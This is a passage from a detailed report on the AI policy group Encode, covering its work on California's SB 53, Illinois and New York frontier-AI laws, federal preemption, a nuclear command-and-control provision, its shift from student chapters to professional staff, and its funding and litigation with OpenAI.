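A company still deals with a different agency and different whistleblower rules in each state, and California usually allows more time to report an incident than the other two states do. The complaint will become stronger if later states follow the template less closely.

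The trade groups also objected to specific parts of SB 53. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's wealth, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's own experts had given the same example when advising against thresholds based on company size. The groups thought a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted the law to state that a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially changed it.

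In Illinois the argument was about audits. TechNet, an association of technology executives, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist for judging AI safety. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting companies could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. His answer doesn't settle what auditors should measure. But checking a company against its own written promises takes less judgement than deciding whether its model is safe, so the weakness Wisor described also makes the audits more workable. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*, reported that other critics said the law would harm innovation and "pick winners".

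### The fight over federal preemption

Congress could override all three laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried and failed late in the year to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order cannot itself repeal a state law.

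By May 2026 Revanur was calling the latest round "our third preemption rodeo". Encode mostly coordinates allies. Adam Billen, one of its executive directors, leads monthly calls for hundreds of them, including religious and family-minded conservatives, mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors. Some want to protect children, and others want to stop companies from cloning their voices. Revanur said it is far easier to unite them against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. The other side has the harder task because the White House, companies and trade associations have to agree on what should replace the state laws. She thought their disagreements had kept them from offering anything that would split her coalition.

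A coalition like this can probably block a bad federal law more easily than it can write a good one. Qureshi asked whether the group might end up pursuing only what everyone could accept. Revanur replied that Encode sets its own limits, for example by having its general counsel check allies' child-safety bills for threats to free speech. She also said the coalition would not accept a federal law unless it was stronger than the state laws it replaced. For Encode, such a law would have to go beyond even Illinois's and give more resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models.

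The state laws still stood in late 2026. The framework the White House was promoting had no legal force, and in September Encode and its allies were still asking Senate leaders to let states go further than Congress. New York opened its register in the autumn, which it would have had little reason to do if a federal law had already displaced the RAISE Act.

Encode's commitment to local experiment has limits, since SB 53 and SB 315 both stop cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The two states replaced local rules with their own, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have put almost nothing in place of the state laws, so Encode's position isn't quite hypocritical. But it does suggest that Encode cares more about having strong rules than about which level of government makes them.

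The 99–1 vote was an impressive result for the moratorium's opponents, but the margin was too large to credit to one organisation. Encode's claim to have built the coalition is more plausible than any claim that it decided the vote.

### Nuclear weapons in the 2025 defence act

Encode's other federal work on catastrophic risk has been less public. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, signed in December 2024, deals with AI in nuclear command and control, the systems that detect an attack and transmit a president's orders. Encode says it "helped develop key aspects" of the section with staff of the two armed services committees, and led a coalition that included former defence officials and arms control experts. It credits Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs with championing the measure.

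Encode goes further on its home page, where it calls the measure "our provision" and says that under US policy AI "must never compromise nuclear safeguards" and a launch must always require "positive human action by the President".

Section 1638 is a statement of policy that the use of AI *should* not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions, which covers the people who execute the order as well as the president who gives it. The section doesn't ban any particular system or set a penalty, so Encode's press release overstated its effect by saying that the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decisions.

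Section 1638 may well be the country's first law on AI in nuclear command, as Sunny Gandhi of Encode said in the press release. The release also described it as the first policy on the subject, but the Defense Department had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 made a similar principle harder to abandon, because a later administration can rewrite a posture review by itself but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

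### How much of this was Encode's doing?

Qureshi raised with Revanur the sceptics' argument that SB 53 might have passed anyway. It was much weaker than SB 1047, and it passed after the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had made people more worried about AI. Revanur agreed that the climate had changed and that the recommendations of Newsom's experts became the "core bones" of the law. But she argued that SB 1047, though it failed, had made SB 53 possible by building the coalition, getting legislators used to the subject and impressing Newsom so much that he commissioned the experts' report.

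The order of events supports her, because Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, in response to the debate over it. She may even have given the experts too much credit. SB 1047 already had the 10²⁶ threshold, published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. It also had the anonymous internal channel, including monthly updates for the employee who used it. SB 53 also departed from the experts' advice by basing its main duties on a company's revenue. Their report gave these ideas the approval of people Newsom had chosen, which may have mattered more to him than the ideas themselves.

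The change in public opinion is only one possible reason the 2025 bill became law. The legislature had already passed a stronger bill in 2024, so Newsom was the one who had to be persuaded. By 2025 he had a weaker bill, advice from his own experts and a more anxious public, and any of these could have persuaded him.

But this is a case for the importance of SB 1047 rather than of Encode. Wiener had become interested in the subject at discussion evenings in San Francisco, and he had two other co-sponsors. Encode's most distinct contributions were recruiting the actors, which Ball confirms, and defending the rules on internal use. But the experts had also written that oversight of internal testing was critical, and the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action were also co-sponsors. Encode's lobbying for the internal-use provision probably helped, but the public record can't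 show that the provision would have died without it.

Its influence in Illinois is even harder to see. Dougherty's report on the signing credits Wisor with helping to shape the bill and doesn't mention Encode. Rewind 93.5 named Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency among those whose concerns led to late amendments. Encode says its staff stood near Governor JB Pritzker at the signing, which shows it was a recognised supporter but not that it changed the text.

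It is also unclear how much the laws themselves change. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and Revanur agrees that many were publishing safety plans voluntarily. A legal duty can still matter if it stops companies from giving up those practices. Anthropic made this argument itself, warning that competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. SB 53 does less to constrain what a company promises, because a developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

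Revanur also argues that each state makes it easier for the next to go further. Illinois fits this pattern, since it copied California's template and added the audits that California had dropped. But New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's example can't explain that vote. After SB 53, New York ended up with a weaker RAISE Act, with penalties much closer to California's. Qureshi had worried that a modest Californian law would lower expectations elsewhere, and New York is some evidence that it did, although industry was also pushing for a weaker law.

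Her best argument may be about the future. She told 80,000 Hours that the "real win" was the "regulatory capacity" the laws build in well-resourced states, rather than the safety plans, because those states could act quickly in an emergency if the federal government did not. She admitted that states often lack expertise and protect sensitive information less well than the federal government does, so Encode now works on how California and New York staff and carry out their laws. In California, from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, the attorney general must report each year on whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether 10²⁶ operations is still the right threshold.

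## How did a student network become a small professional staff with a new name?

As late as January 2024, in the *Bulletin* interview that Encode Justice reprinted, Revanur said that every member of her group was in high school or college. Over the next two and a half years, a few students stayed on after college to run it, people with experience in law and government joined them, and the chapters dropped out of view. The group also removed "Justice" from its name, apparently without explaining why. Encode now advises states on how to carry out frontier AI laws, which is work for lawyers and former legislative aides.

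### A central team and its chapters

By the end of 2021 Encode Justice had a growing number of local groups and a central team that handled advocacy, education and policy. According to Mic, an executive team of 12 high-school and three college students ran the organisation. Metz reported that at least one of the leaders was too young for a driving licence.

Revanur had modelled the group on a professional advocacy organisation, and its positions included directors of advocacy, education and external affairs. According to Encode Justice's *Pranav Jaganathan*, the student who had managed the group's finances since its founding helped incorporate it as a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can make lobbying its main activity.

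Many recruits came through social media. Mrudula Rapaka, a high-school student in Virginia, saw Revanur's Instagram posts about the bail algorithm in 2020 and began phoning voters on the other side of the country. A year later she was helping direct the group's advocacy. Encode Justice also grew in 2021 by merging with Data4Humanity, a smaller student group.

The pandemic also helped. Kashyap Rajesh, the student misidentified by his high school's software, led the Illinois chapter and later ran all the chapters. He told Boston University that members sometimes called COVID-19 "a blessing in disguise". They had founded the group online, so they could work with students in Korea, Egypt or India over Zoom and Slack.

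The group had more than a dozen American chapters in 2021, over 40 worldwide when Rajesh was running them, and over 50 by 2024. It called them "autonomous", and they varied in size and ambition. Some were probably little more than school clubs, like the one at Lambert High School in Georgia. *Uploaded and Encoded*, an article in the school's student newspaper, The Lambert Post, profiled one of that chapter's officers.

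The North Carolina chapter was more ambitious. In June 2024 its leader, Siri M., described its work to EFF, which runs a network of local digital-rights groups that the chapter had joined. Most members lived around the Research Triangle, the state's cluster of universities and technology companies. After winning support from the civil rights group Emancipate NC and the organisers of a local security conference, the chapter had lobbied Cary's town council to adopt the ACLU's model law on police surveillance. It had also lobbied the state legislature for a bill on social media addiction and young people's data, run a workshop on AI in policing, and collected students' accounts of surveillance at school. It had written policy memos too, including one for legislators and journalists on who mattered in the state's technology politics.

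Siri didn't say whether Cary adopted the law. She planned a national campaign on facial recognition and a local one on the surveillance of immigrants. So a month after the national leaders called for a global AI authority, at least one active chapter was still working on the 2021 agenda.

The ideas in AI 2030 came from people closer to the centre of Encode Justice. Three of its five authors sat on the group's Issue Advisory Council in 2024: Adam Billen and Luke Drago under democracy, and Lysander Mawby under national security. The council had 22 members divided among seven subjects. National security had five members, the most of any subject, and criminal justice, the group's original subject, had four.

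### How many members did it have?

All the figures below seem to come from Revanur or the group's own publicity, in some cases by way of a journalist.

| Date | Reported size | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 10 friends and classmates | Thomson Reuters Foundation profile, reprinted by Encode Justice |
| Summer 2020 | 15 teenagers besides Revanur | Metz |
| Summer 2020 | "20 or 30 kids" | *Bulletin* interview, reprinted by Encode Justice |
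| September 2021 | About 250 volunteers in 25 countries | Metz |
| December 2021 | 250 members in 25 countries | Mic |
| May 2023 | 600 students in 30 countries | Politico profile, reprinted by Encode Justice |
| May 2023 | 600 students from 40 countries | The Williams Record |
| Summer 2023 | 700 students | Revanur's speaker biography for the SXSW festival (Encode) |
| September 2023 | 800 members in 30 countries | TIME profile, reprinted by Encode Justice |
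| January 2024 | 900 members in 30 countries | *Bulletin* interview, reprinted by Encode Justice |
| June 2024 | Over 1,000 students in 30 countries | EFF |
| Late 2024 | 1,300 young people | Press releases by Encode |

The trend is believable, but the figures don't always agree. The group's youth letter of May 2023 gave 40 countries, while Politico gave 30. Later publicity referred to 40 American states and 30 countries, so someone may have mixed up the two numbers. In November 2024 Encode Justice's home page still had both "1,000" and "nearly 1,000", although a press release about a death that October gave 1,300. The home page was probably out of date.

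A bigger problem is that the group never defined what a member was. Metz and Mic used "volunteers" and "members" for the same 250 people, and later publicity counted students in a "community". People could join the North Carolina chapter by filling in a form, so a student who did that and never came back may have counted the same as one who phoned officials every weekend. The totals may also be cumulative. If members had to be in high school or college, as Revanur said, some should have left each year as they graduated, but the reported number never falls.

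Even if these figures are accurate, 1,300 students across 40 states and 30 countries average about 19 per state or foreign country. A group that size could hold a workshop or visit a town council, but few legislators would have noticed it as a bloc of constituents, especially since many members were too young to vote.

### From student directors to a paid staff

After Revanur, Sunny Gandhi was the first of the present leaders to hold a senior post. He was vice president of political affairs while in the final year of a computer science degree at Indiana University, according to Encode Justice's *Sunny Gandhi*. He had published research on the 2022 midterm elections and on language models in legal reasoning. He had also interned at NASA and the consultancy Deloitte, and his 2026 biography describes these internships as "technical roles". By late November 2024, Encode Justice listed his location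 as Washington.

Billen moved up from the advisory council and was vice president of public policy by October 2024. He studied data science, political science and Russian at American University, according to Encode's *Adam Billen*. Before Encode, he ran a successful school board campaign in Seattle and worked on public opinion research at the consultancy FGS Global, according to Tech Policy Press' *Adam Billen*.

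Nathan Calvin came from outside the student network. He holds a law degree and a master's in public policy from Stanford, and had spent a year as a technology policy fellow on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee. As senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, he led its work with Senator Wiener and Encode on SB 1047, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. He had moved to Encode by August 2025, when OpenAI served him with a subpoena. Encode had thus hired one of the main lawyers from an organisation that had co-sponsored a bill with it, so its ties to the AI safety community now included staff as well as joint statements and signatures.

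Encode was by then part student network and part professional staff, and descriptions of it from the autumn of 2025 varied widely. On 19 September, Encode's *Policy Advisor* (2025) advertised a job in Washington, at a salary of $120,000 to $180,000, that involved drafting bill text, writing coalition letters, supporting lobbying and sometimes working weekends. The advertisement did not mention students or chapters. Six days later, *Encode AI* (2025), a University of Illinois School of Information Sciences notice for a guest lecture by Rajesh, called Encode a "student-led non-profit". On 10 October, Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) reported that Encode had only three full-time employees. Gandhi explained that Revanur was not one of them because she was still in college.

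All three accounts can be accurate. The president and at least one vice president were students, while a few paid graduates did most of the lobbying. In the previous year, Encode had helped negotiate SB 53 and fight the federal moratorium with only a few full-time staff.

The students left the staff list soon afterwards. In early 2026, Encode Justice's old web address still led to a list of nine people. Gandhi and Billen were now co-executive directors, although their biographies still called them vice presidents. Two of the nine were students who had been with the group since 2021. Rajesh, then at Cornell University, was director of public education, and Adrian Klaits, at the University of Virginia, was director of international affairs. A later list by Encode had seven names and included neither student.

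By the middle of the year Encode had ten staff. Besides Revanur, Gandhi, Billen and Calvin, they were:

- **Brian McGrail, senior policy counsel:** a lawyer who had worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, advised the deputy secretary of commerce and clerked for two federal judges.
- **Seve Christian, director of California policy:** an aide in the state legislature for seven years and the lead legislative staffer on SB 53.
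- **Claire Larkin, policy adviser:** a former chief of staff at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.
- **Ben Snyder, policy adviser:** an economics graduate who had researched biosecurity policy at Texas A&M University.
- **Jesse Rothman, policy adviser:** a former director of the Council on Criminal Justice's task force on AI.
- **Holly Branco, operations associate:** a former operations manager at a nonprofit concerned with trees.

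Only Revanur, Gandhi and Billen had held posts in the group under its old name. Of the newcomers' previous jobs, Rothman's was the closest to the subject the students started with. Perhaps the most telling appointment was Christian, the aide who had handled SB 53 for the legislature. Revanur complained to 80,000 Hours that technology companies' lobbyists are familiar faces in state capitals, with relationships going back five, ten or 15 years, and hiring Christian gave Encode some of the same advantage.

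It also reversed a position she had taken in public. In a 2023 *Washington Post* article, which Encode Justice reprinted, she objected that policymakers put too much weight on a doctorate in computer science or "years working on the Hill", and too little on young people's "lived experience". Three years later, her staff included several people with credentials of this kind.

Revanur stayed on as president through these changes, though in May 2023 she told The Williams Record that she should soon pass the group to a younger leader, so that it would stay "in the hands of a true young person". She was 18 then, and she was still president at 21, after moving to Stanford and finishing her studies there. The organisation has kept its founders as they grew older instead of replacing its leaders every few years, as a student group has to.

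### What happened to the chapters?

Encode does not seem to have announced that it was closing its chapters or ending its ties with them. The remaining record is a series of web pages, several undated, on which the chapters become less prominent and then disappear.

The student chapters outlived the change of name. Encode's *Our Chapters*, which uses the new name, gave the membership as 1,300 and invited students to start a chapter if their state or country had none. A revision to the text shows the group's move toward AI safety. Under the old name, Encode Justice had praised members for standing up to "techno-authoritarianism in Egypt or school surveillance in New Jersey". The new version kept the Egyptian example but replaced the New Jersey one with members "advancing AI safety bills in California".

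Katherine He, a third-year student at Yale, was for a time vice president of global chapter programmes. She directed the chapters' legislative work, organised a national campaign against deepfakes in schools and built an online tracker of deepfake incidents, according to Encode's *Katherine He*. Nobody on the early 2026 staff list had that job. Rajesh's entry mentioned the chapters only as something he had built up, and a few months later he was no longer on the list. In August 2026 Encode's home page did not mention chapters, members or students.

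The national organisation probably stopped supporting chapters between 2025 and the middle of 2026, more likely by letting the support lapse than by formally closing the chapters. They were autonomous, so there may have been little to close. High-school chapters lose their leaders to graduation every year, and without someone in the national organisation to find replacements, many would have faded on their own. Some may have carried on independently. *Encode Justice GA*, an undated entry in the Electronic Frontier Alliance's directory of EFF's local allies, still lists the Georgia chapter under the old name.

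### Why Revanur gave up on volunteers

Revanur gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for leaving the volunteer model. First, Encode Justice could get many people in one state to phone their member of Congress, but she found it "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". Second, building a network of unpaid teenagers and college students took more effort than the benefits justified.

The group's early record mostly supports her, since larger organisations did most of the work in its campaigns. But other young volunteers had more influence. In 2023 the *Washington Post* reported on how Design It For Us, a student coalition to which Revanur also belonged, had worked on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress. An aide to Senate Democrats said the students had played a key part in persuading lawmakers to drop a requirement that teenagers get a parent's consent to use online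 platforms. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the bill's lead sponsor, said their campaign had "significantly changed my perspective".

The consent requirement was a specific change to a bill, not just the sort of compliment politicians readily give young people, and it concerned the students' own lives. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the AI Bill of Rights, made a similar point in the same article, saying that Encode Justice's members had brought policy issues "to life" by describing cameras in their school hallways and the anxiety that constant surveillance caused them. Teenagers can't give such first-hand testimony about an AI model escaping human control. Legislators working on frontier AI bills want to know how to define a covered model or who should receive an incident report, and a lawyer can help them more with those questions. The change of agenda may therefore have done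 as much to end the volunteer model as the difficulty of organising students, although Revanur didn't give it as a reason.

Her second reason, she said, was that people's opinions on AI are diverse and often vague, so she could not credibly claim to be "the voice of the people". She would rather bring in groups with settled views, such as the bereaved mothers in the coalition against preemption, and let them speak for themselves. This is a change from January 2024, when she told Drollette that a movement of 900 students stood behind her and that it was wrong to call her generation apathetic. The network had never been a good sample of young people's opinion, because its members already cared enough about AI to join.

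Qureshi countered that the public had become "incredibly angry about AI", and said she would have guessed that a grassroots organisation was better placed to use that anger than a professional one. Revanur answered by describing how hard it had been to organise students. That difficulty is a good reason not to rebuild the old network, but it doesn't rule out a mass organisation of adults with money and paid organisers.

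Some of her other remarks favour Qureshi's side. She said that Encode could make a compelling case, build all the right relationships and still "get clobbered by industry", which has far more money and lobbyists. She also dismissed the super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaign against AI regulation as increasingly "a paper tiger". She argued that it is hard to win elections with money when the public is paying attention and leans the other way. If public opinion is the one thing the industry can't buy, organising it should be very valuable.

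Revanur didn't expect many people to base their votes on AI in the 2026 midterm elections, and she noticed that the messages catching on with the public were about data centres and lost jobs. A mass movement built on that anger might well fight a local data centre before it fought for audits of frontier models, and its leaders would have to follow. Revanur had seemed ready to take such risks in 2023, when she told Politico that the group expected to expand "direct action" because it had "youth on the ground", and she did not rule out confrontational tactics. A staff of ten gives her much more control over what Encode asks for, but it leaves Encode relying on allies for mass support, which they can withdraw.

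### From "Encode Justice" to "Encode"

The group changed its name around the turn of 2025. Copies of its website from 20 and 23 November 2024 still have the old name and address. By 13 January 2025, Drollette's interview was available at a new web address without the word "justice". A press release from December about deepfakes uses both names. Its final section, headed "About Encode Justice", begins "Encode is the world's first and largest youth movement" but returns to "Encode Justice" in the next sentence.

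Encode's October 2024 press release on the death of Sewell Setzer III makes the name change harder to date, because it already has the new name and email addresses. Either the staff began using the name before they changed the website, or they edited old statements afterwards.

Less than a year earlier, Revanur had defended the old name. In the *Bulletin* interview she called it "a call to action, instead of a call to shut things down", and said that its message "still holds true". On its 2024 home page Encode Justice described the name as a "guiding philosophy" of encoding "justice and safety" into technology, and summed up its mission as "encode, not end code". The pun works as well without "Justice", as does the reassurance that the group isn't hostile to technology, which Encode now expresses by calling itself "pro-human" and "pro-AI".

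Encode does not appear to have publicly explained why it dropped "Justice" from its name. The word may no longer have described its work. The change may also have been political. Donald Trump had won the presidential election on 5 November, and Encode might have expected Republicans, whose votes it needed for the deepfake bills, to be less receptive to a group called Encode Justice. The timing and the new vocabulary of that December fit this explanation, but if the October statement is in its original form, the staff had chosen the name before the election. The simplest explanation is that "Encode" is shorter. That may be enough, though it wouldn't explain why other words disappeared at about the same time.

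In *About Me*, an undated page from her time as a student activist, Revanur wrote that her group led "a global movement for human rights and justice under AI" and opposed "bias, discrimination, and surveillance".

| Date | How the group described itself | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A youth-led international organisation for human rights, democracy and equity | The Good Robot |
| Summer 2023 | The largest network of young people advancing "human-centered" AI | Encode |
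| Mid-2024 | A global youth movement for "safe, equitable AI" | EFF |
| October 2024 | A youth movement for "safe and responsible" AI | Encode |
| Late December 2024 | "A leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" | Encode |
| September 2025 | An advocate of "responsible AI development that serves the public interest" | Encode |
| August 2026 | "A small advocacy team" that fights "to make AI work for the American people" | Encode |

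In Encode's descriptions of itself, "responsible" replaced "equitable", then the references to youth disappeared, and by 2026 a group that had advertised members on every inhabited continent was addressing Americans. Some of these changes were ordinary adjustments for different readers. The national security description comes from the press release on nuclear weapons, whose readers would not have cared about a youth movement, and Encode still called itself "youth-led" in a release on deepfakes earlier that month. In 2025 an Encode page about its work still listed AI literacy workshops for underserved young people in Chicago and testimony in favour of limits on facial recognition. By August 2026, the older language no longer appeared on the home page.

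Revanur's biography changed in a similar way. In 2024 Encode described her as a student who liked to boast about her tolerance of spicy food, make playlists in foreign languages and play GeoGuessr, an online geography game. The next version, under the new name, kept her awards and press coverage but left out the hobbies. Encode did not explain there why she founded the group. The line about "making AI go well" first appeared in 2026, by which time Rajesh and Klaits were no longer on the staff list.

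Her spoken account of Encode's origins has changed in the same direction. In 2021 she told The Good Robot that she had been "outraged" to find almost no young people fighting Proposition 25, and that she wanted to recreate the youth movements on climate and guns. In 2026 she told 80,000 Hours that she had thought AI was "very underpriced politically" and would one day be a top issue for voters, so it needed a massive investment in advocacy. Both accounts describe a cause that too few people had noticed, but in the second she sounds more like a political strategist than the leader of a youth movement.

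## Who funds Encode, and how independent is it?

Encode needed new funding as it shifted from student volunteers to lawyers and policy advisers in Washington. Its early grants came from foundations that support young activists or "responsible technology". The largest grants with published amounts came later, from two funders concerned with catastrophic risk. Much of its current income can't be traced.

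### Who gave what, and when

The only grant Revanur put a figure on in 2021 was the $5,000 from the We Are Family Foundation. By 2023 the group's main funder was the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, set up with his wife. Neither organisation appears to have published the amount. According to InfluenceWatch, the group's website that October listed other funders, including America's Promise Alliance, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors.

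Omidyar money may also have reached the group indirectly. In February 2023 Omidyar Network and ten partners announced that they had put $1.5 million into the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, a new fund for youth-led groups (*First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology*, 2023). Hopelab, one of the partners, listed Encode Justice among the grantees and described it as fighting for "human rights, accountability, and justice" in AI. InfluenceWatch reported that by November the fund had $2 million for at least 26 grantees, so the average grant was at most about $77,000.

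Encode's first published grants from AI safety funders date from 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future. Its assessors recommend grants, and wealthy donors pay them. Through SFF, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gave Encode $50,000 in the 2024 round and $516,000 in the 2025 round.

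The other AI safety funder was the Future of Life Institute, which had issued a joint statement with Encode Justice in October 2023. It gave $250,000, according to its page *Encode* (2025). That page is dated 1 February 2025, but the institute's *2024 Grants* dates the award to 2024.

| Date | Funder | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2021 | We Are Family Foundation | $5,000 |
| By May 2023 | Omidyar Network | None |
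| 2023 | Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund | None for Encode Justice |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $50,000 |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $516,000 |
| Named as supporters in 2026 | Archewell Foundation, Heising-Simons Foundation and others | None |

The three grants from AI safety funders total $816,000 over two years. The 2025 grant would have paid for about three policy advisers for a year at the salary Encode was offering that September, which fits the three full-time employees it had at the time. But ten people would cost $1.2 million a year in salaries alone, even at $120,000 each, the bottom of the advertised range, and SFF's main round for 2026 has no grant to Encode. Some of the ten may earn less or work part-time, but Encode must still have substantial income that neither it nor its donors have itemised.

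On its home page, Encode names seven institutional supporters, without amounts, and mentions "a variety of individual donors". A shorter version of the notice names only the Youth Power Fund, the Archewell Foundation (Prince Harry and Meghan's charity) and the Heising-Simons Foundation, followed by "and others". That version omits both AI safety funders. The list may just have been cut to fit small screens, but the cut leaves out the source of every large grant whose size is public.

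### How fiscal sponsorship hides the accounts

The group's earlier finances are harder to reconstruct because it was a fiscally sponsored project, meaning that an established nonprofit accepted donations for it, held the money and paid the bills. Sponsors usually keep a percentage as a fee. Donors can get a tax deduction, and the sponsored group doesn't need its own tax exemption or accounts department. The arrangement suited Encode because its founder was 15 and couldn't easily sign a binding contract.

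Encode Justice's sponsor was Future Incubator, a joint programme of the advocacy group March On and its youth-led Future Coalition, according to InfluenceWatch. SFF paid its 2024 grant to the March On Foundation, but by the 2025 round it was paying Encode's own legal entity, Encode AI Corporation.

A sponsor files one tax return covering all its projects. An outsider can see the sponsor's total income and spending, but usually not each project's share, what its leaders earned or which donations were meant for it. The Youth Power Fund is itself a sponsored project of Hopelab, which adds another intermediary. In June 2023 the Hewlett Foundation gave Hopelab $200,000 for the fund (Hewlett Foundation, *Hopelab For The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund*). Some of that money could have passed through Hopelab and then March On to Encode Justice without Hewlett appearing on Encode Justice's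 list of funders.

None of this is improper, and many small charities start this way. Encode's move to its own corporation should make its totals easier to find, since American nonprofits file annual returns that the public can read. Those returns would show how much Encode raised, but the public copies generally don't have to name donors.

### Did the money change the agenda?

Encode Justice's grants from AI safety donors came after it had taken up their subject, which suggests that the donors didn't bring about its change of direction. Revanur announced the change around the beginning of May 2023. Tallinn's first grant through SFF came in the 2024 round, at least eight months later, and SFF's tables for 2022 and 2023 don't include the group. The Future of Life Institute's grant also came in 2024, after the joint statement.

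The group's known funders in May 2023 had backed its older agenda, and the Youth Power Fund had begun taking applications only that February.

The dates don't rule out an unrecorded gift from an individual or the hope of future grants. AI safety groups were visibly well funded in 2023. In the second half of that year alone, SFF's assessors recommended $909,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $420,000 for its lobbying arm. But if Encode had been seeking that money, AI 2030 would probably have focused more on catastrophic risk, which was still only one of its many subjects. Revanur's explanation, that using ChatGPT had changed her mind, fits the dates better.

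Money is a more plausible explanation for the group's later changes. The large grants arrived as it was replacing its student network with professionals and concentrating on frontier models. Donors can have this effect without giving any instructions, because a group will put its staff on work that brings in half a million dollars rather than work that brings in grants of perhaps $77,000.

There is some evidence against this too. The AI safety funders gave general support, which Encode could spend as it chose, and it continued to work on deepfakes and children's safety, neither a typical concern of donors worried about extinction. Revanur had other reasons for giving up on volunteers. Encode's grant applications would help separate these explanations, especially any unsuccessful ones for work on policing or facial recognition. If it had sought grants for that work and been turned down, money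 would look like a cause. If it had stopped applying, its leaders had probably already lost interest.

### A rule that leaves out investors

Encode says on its home page that it doesn't accept money from "corporations, foreign governments, or executives at top AI companies". Under this rule it could not take a donation from OpenAI, Sam Altman, or Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Encode gives up potentially large donations this way, but it also avoids the simplest conflict of interest, in which a company funds lobbying over its own regulation.

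But the rule doesn't cover former executives, or employees below executive rank whose shares may be worth millions, and it doesn't define a "top" company. It also doesn't mention investors, which matters because Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and supported SB 53 and the Illinois law. An investor can gain from a law that hurts a competitor just as an executive can.

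Tallinn also funded Encode's partners. In the 2024 round he gave $1,621,000 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice, and in 2025 he gave $383,000 to the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53. So two of the three co-sponsors of each bill received money from him. Legislators might have thought the co-sponsors' support was more independent than it was.

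But there is little sign that Tallinn was trying to help Anthropic. The laws apply to Anthropic and its rivals. In SFF's 2026 round he also gave just over $1 million to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, including Anthropic's. An investor who cared mainly about his shares would probably not fund that. Encode could address the question more directly by extending its rule to people with large stakes in AI companies, or by naming the donors who have them.

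### The brief against OpenAI's restructuring

Encode's independence became a public issue because of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and pledged $1 billion in donations, as OpenAI (2025) recounted in its counterclaims. In the lawsuit, he asked a federal court in California to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business.

Encode supported that request in an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to a case but wants to inform the judge. The court's stamp on Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) shows that Encode filed on 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Two other accounts give later dates. In a press release dated 29 December 2024, Encode (2024) wrote that it had filed the brief "today", and Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it was in "early 2025".

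The lawyers argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to its mission of safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI planned to transfer control to a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh the public good against its shareholders' financial interests. The lawyers wrote that the directors of such a company owe no duty to the public under Delaware law.

They gave two examples of what the public might lose. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. They doubted that a company obliged to seek profits could keep this promise. The nonprofit board could also cancel investors' shares if safety required it, but it would lose that power in the new structure. They concluded that the nonprofit should not sell its control at any price.

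Encode backed only this part of Musk's case. The position was also common among people worried about AI safety, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, whom Encode quoted in its press release, so Encode's support doesn't suggest that Musk was paying for it. The lawyers also stated that nobody except Encode and its counsel had contributed money intended to fund the brief. That is a meaningful assurance to a court, but it covers only the brief, and it would not have to name someone who gave Encode general support without mentioning the lawsuit.

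The court accepted the brief but later refused one from former OpenAI employees, according to the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*. In March 2025, the judge declined to halt OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI eventually completed a revised version. Encode now lists an improved outcome, including more money for OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, among its wins.

### What OpenAI asked for

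In early August 2025, while California's legislature was still debating SB 53, OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that deputies often serve subpoenas part-time and that the company's law firm had told him someone phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery.

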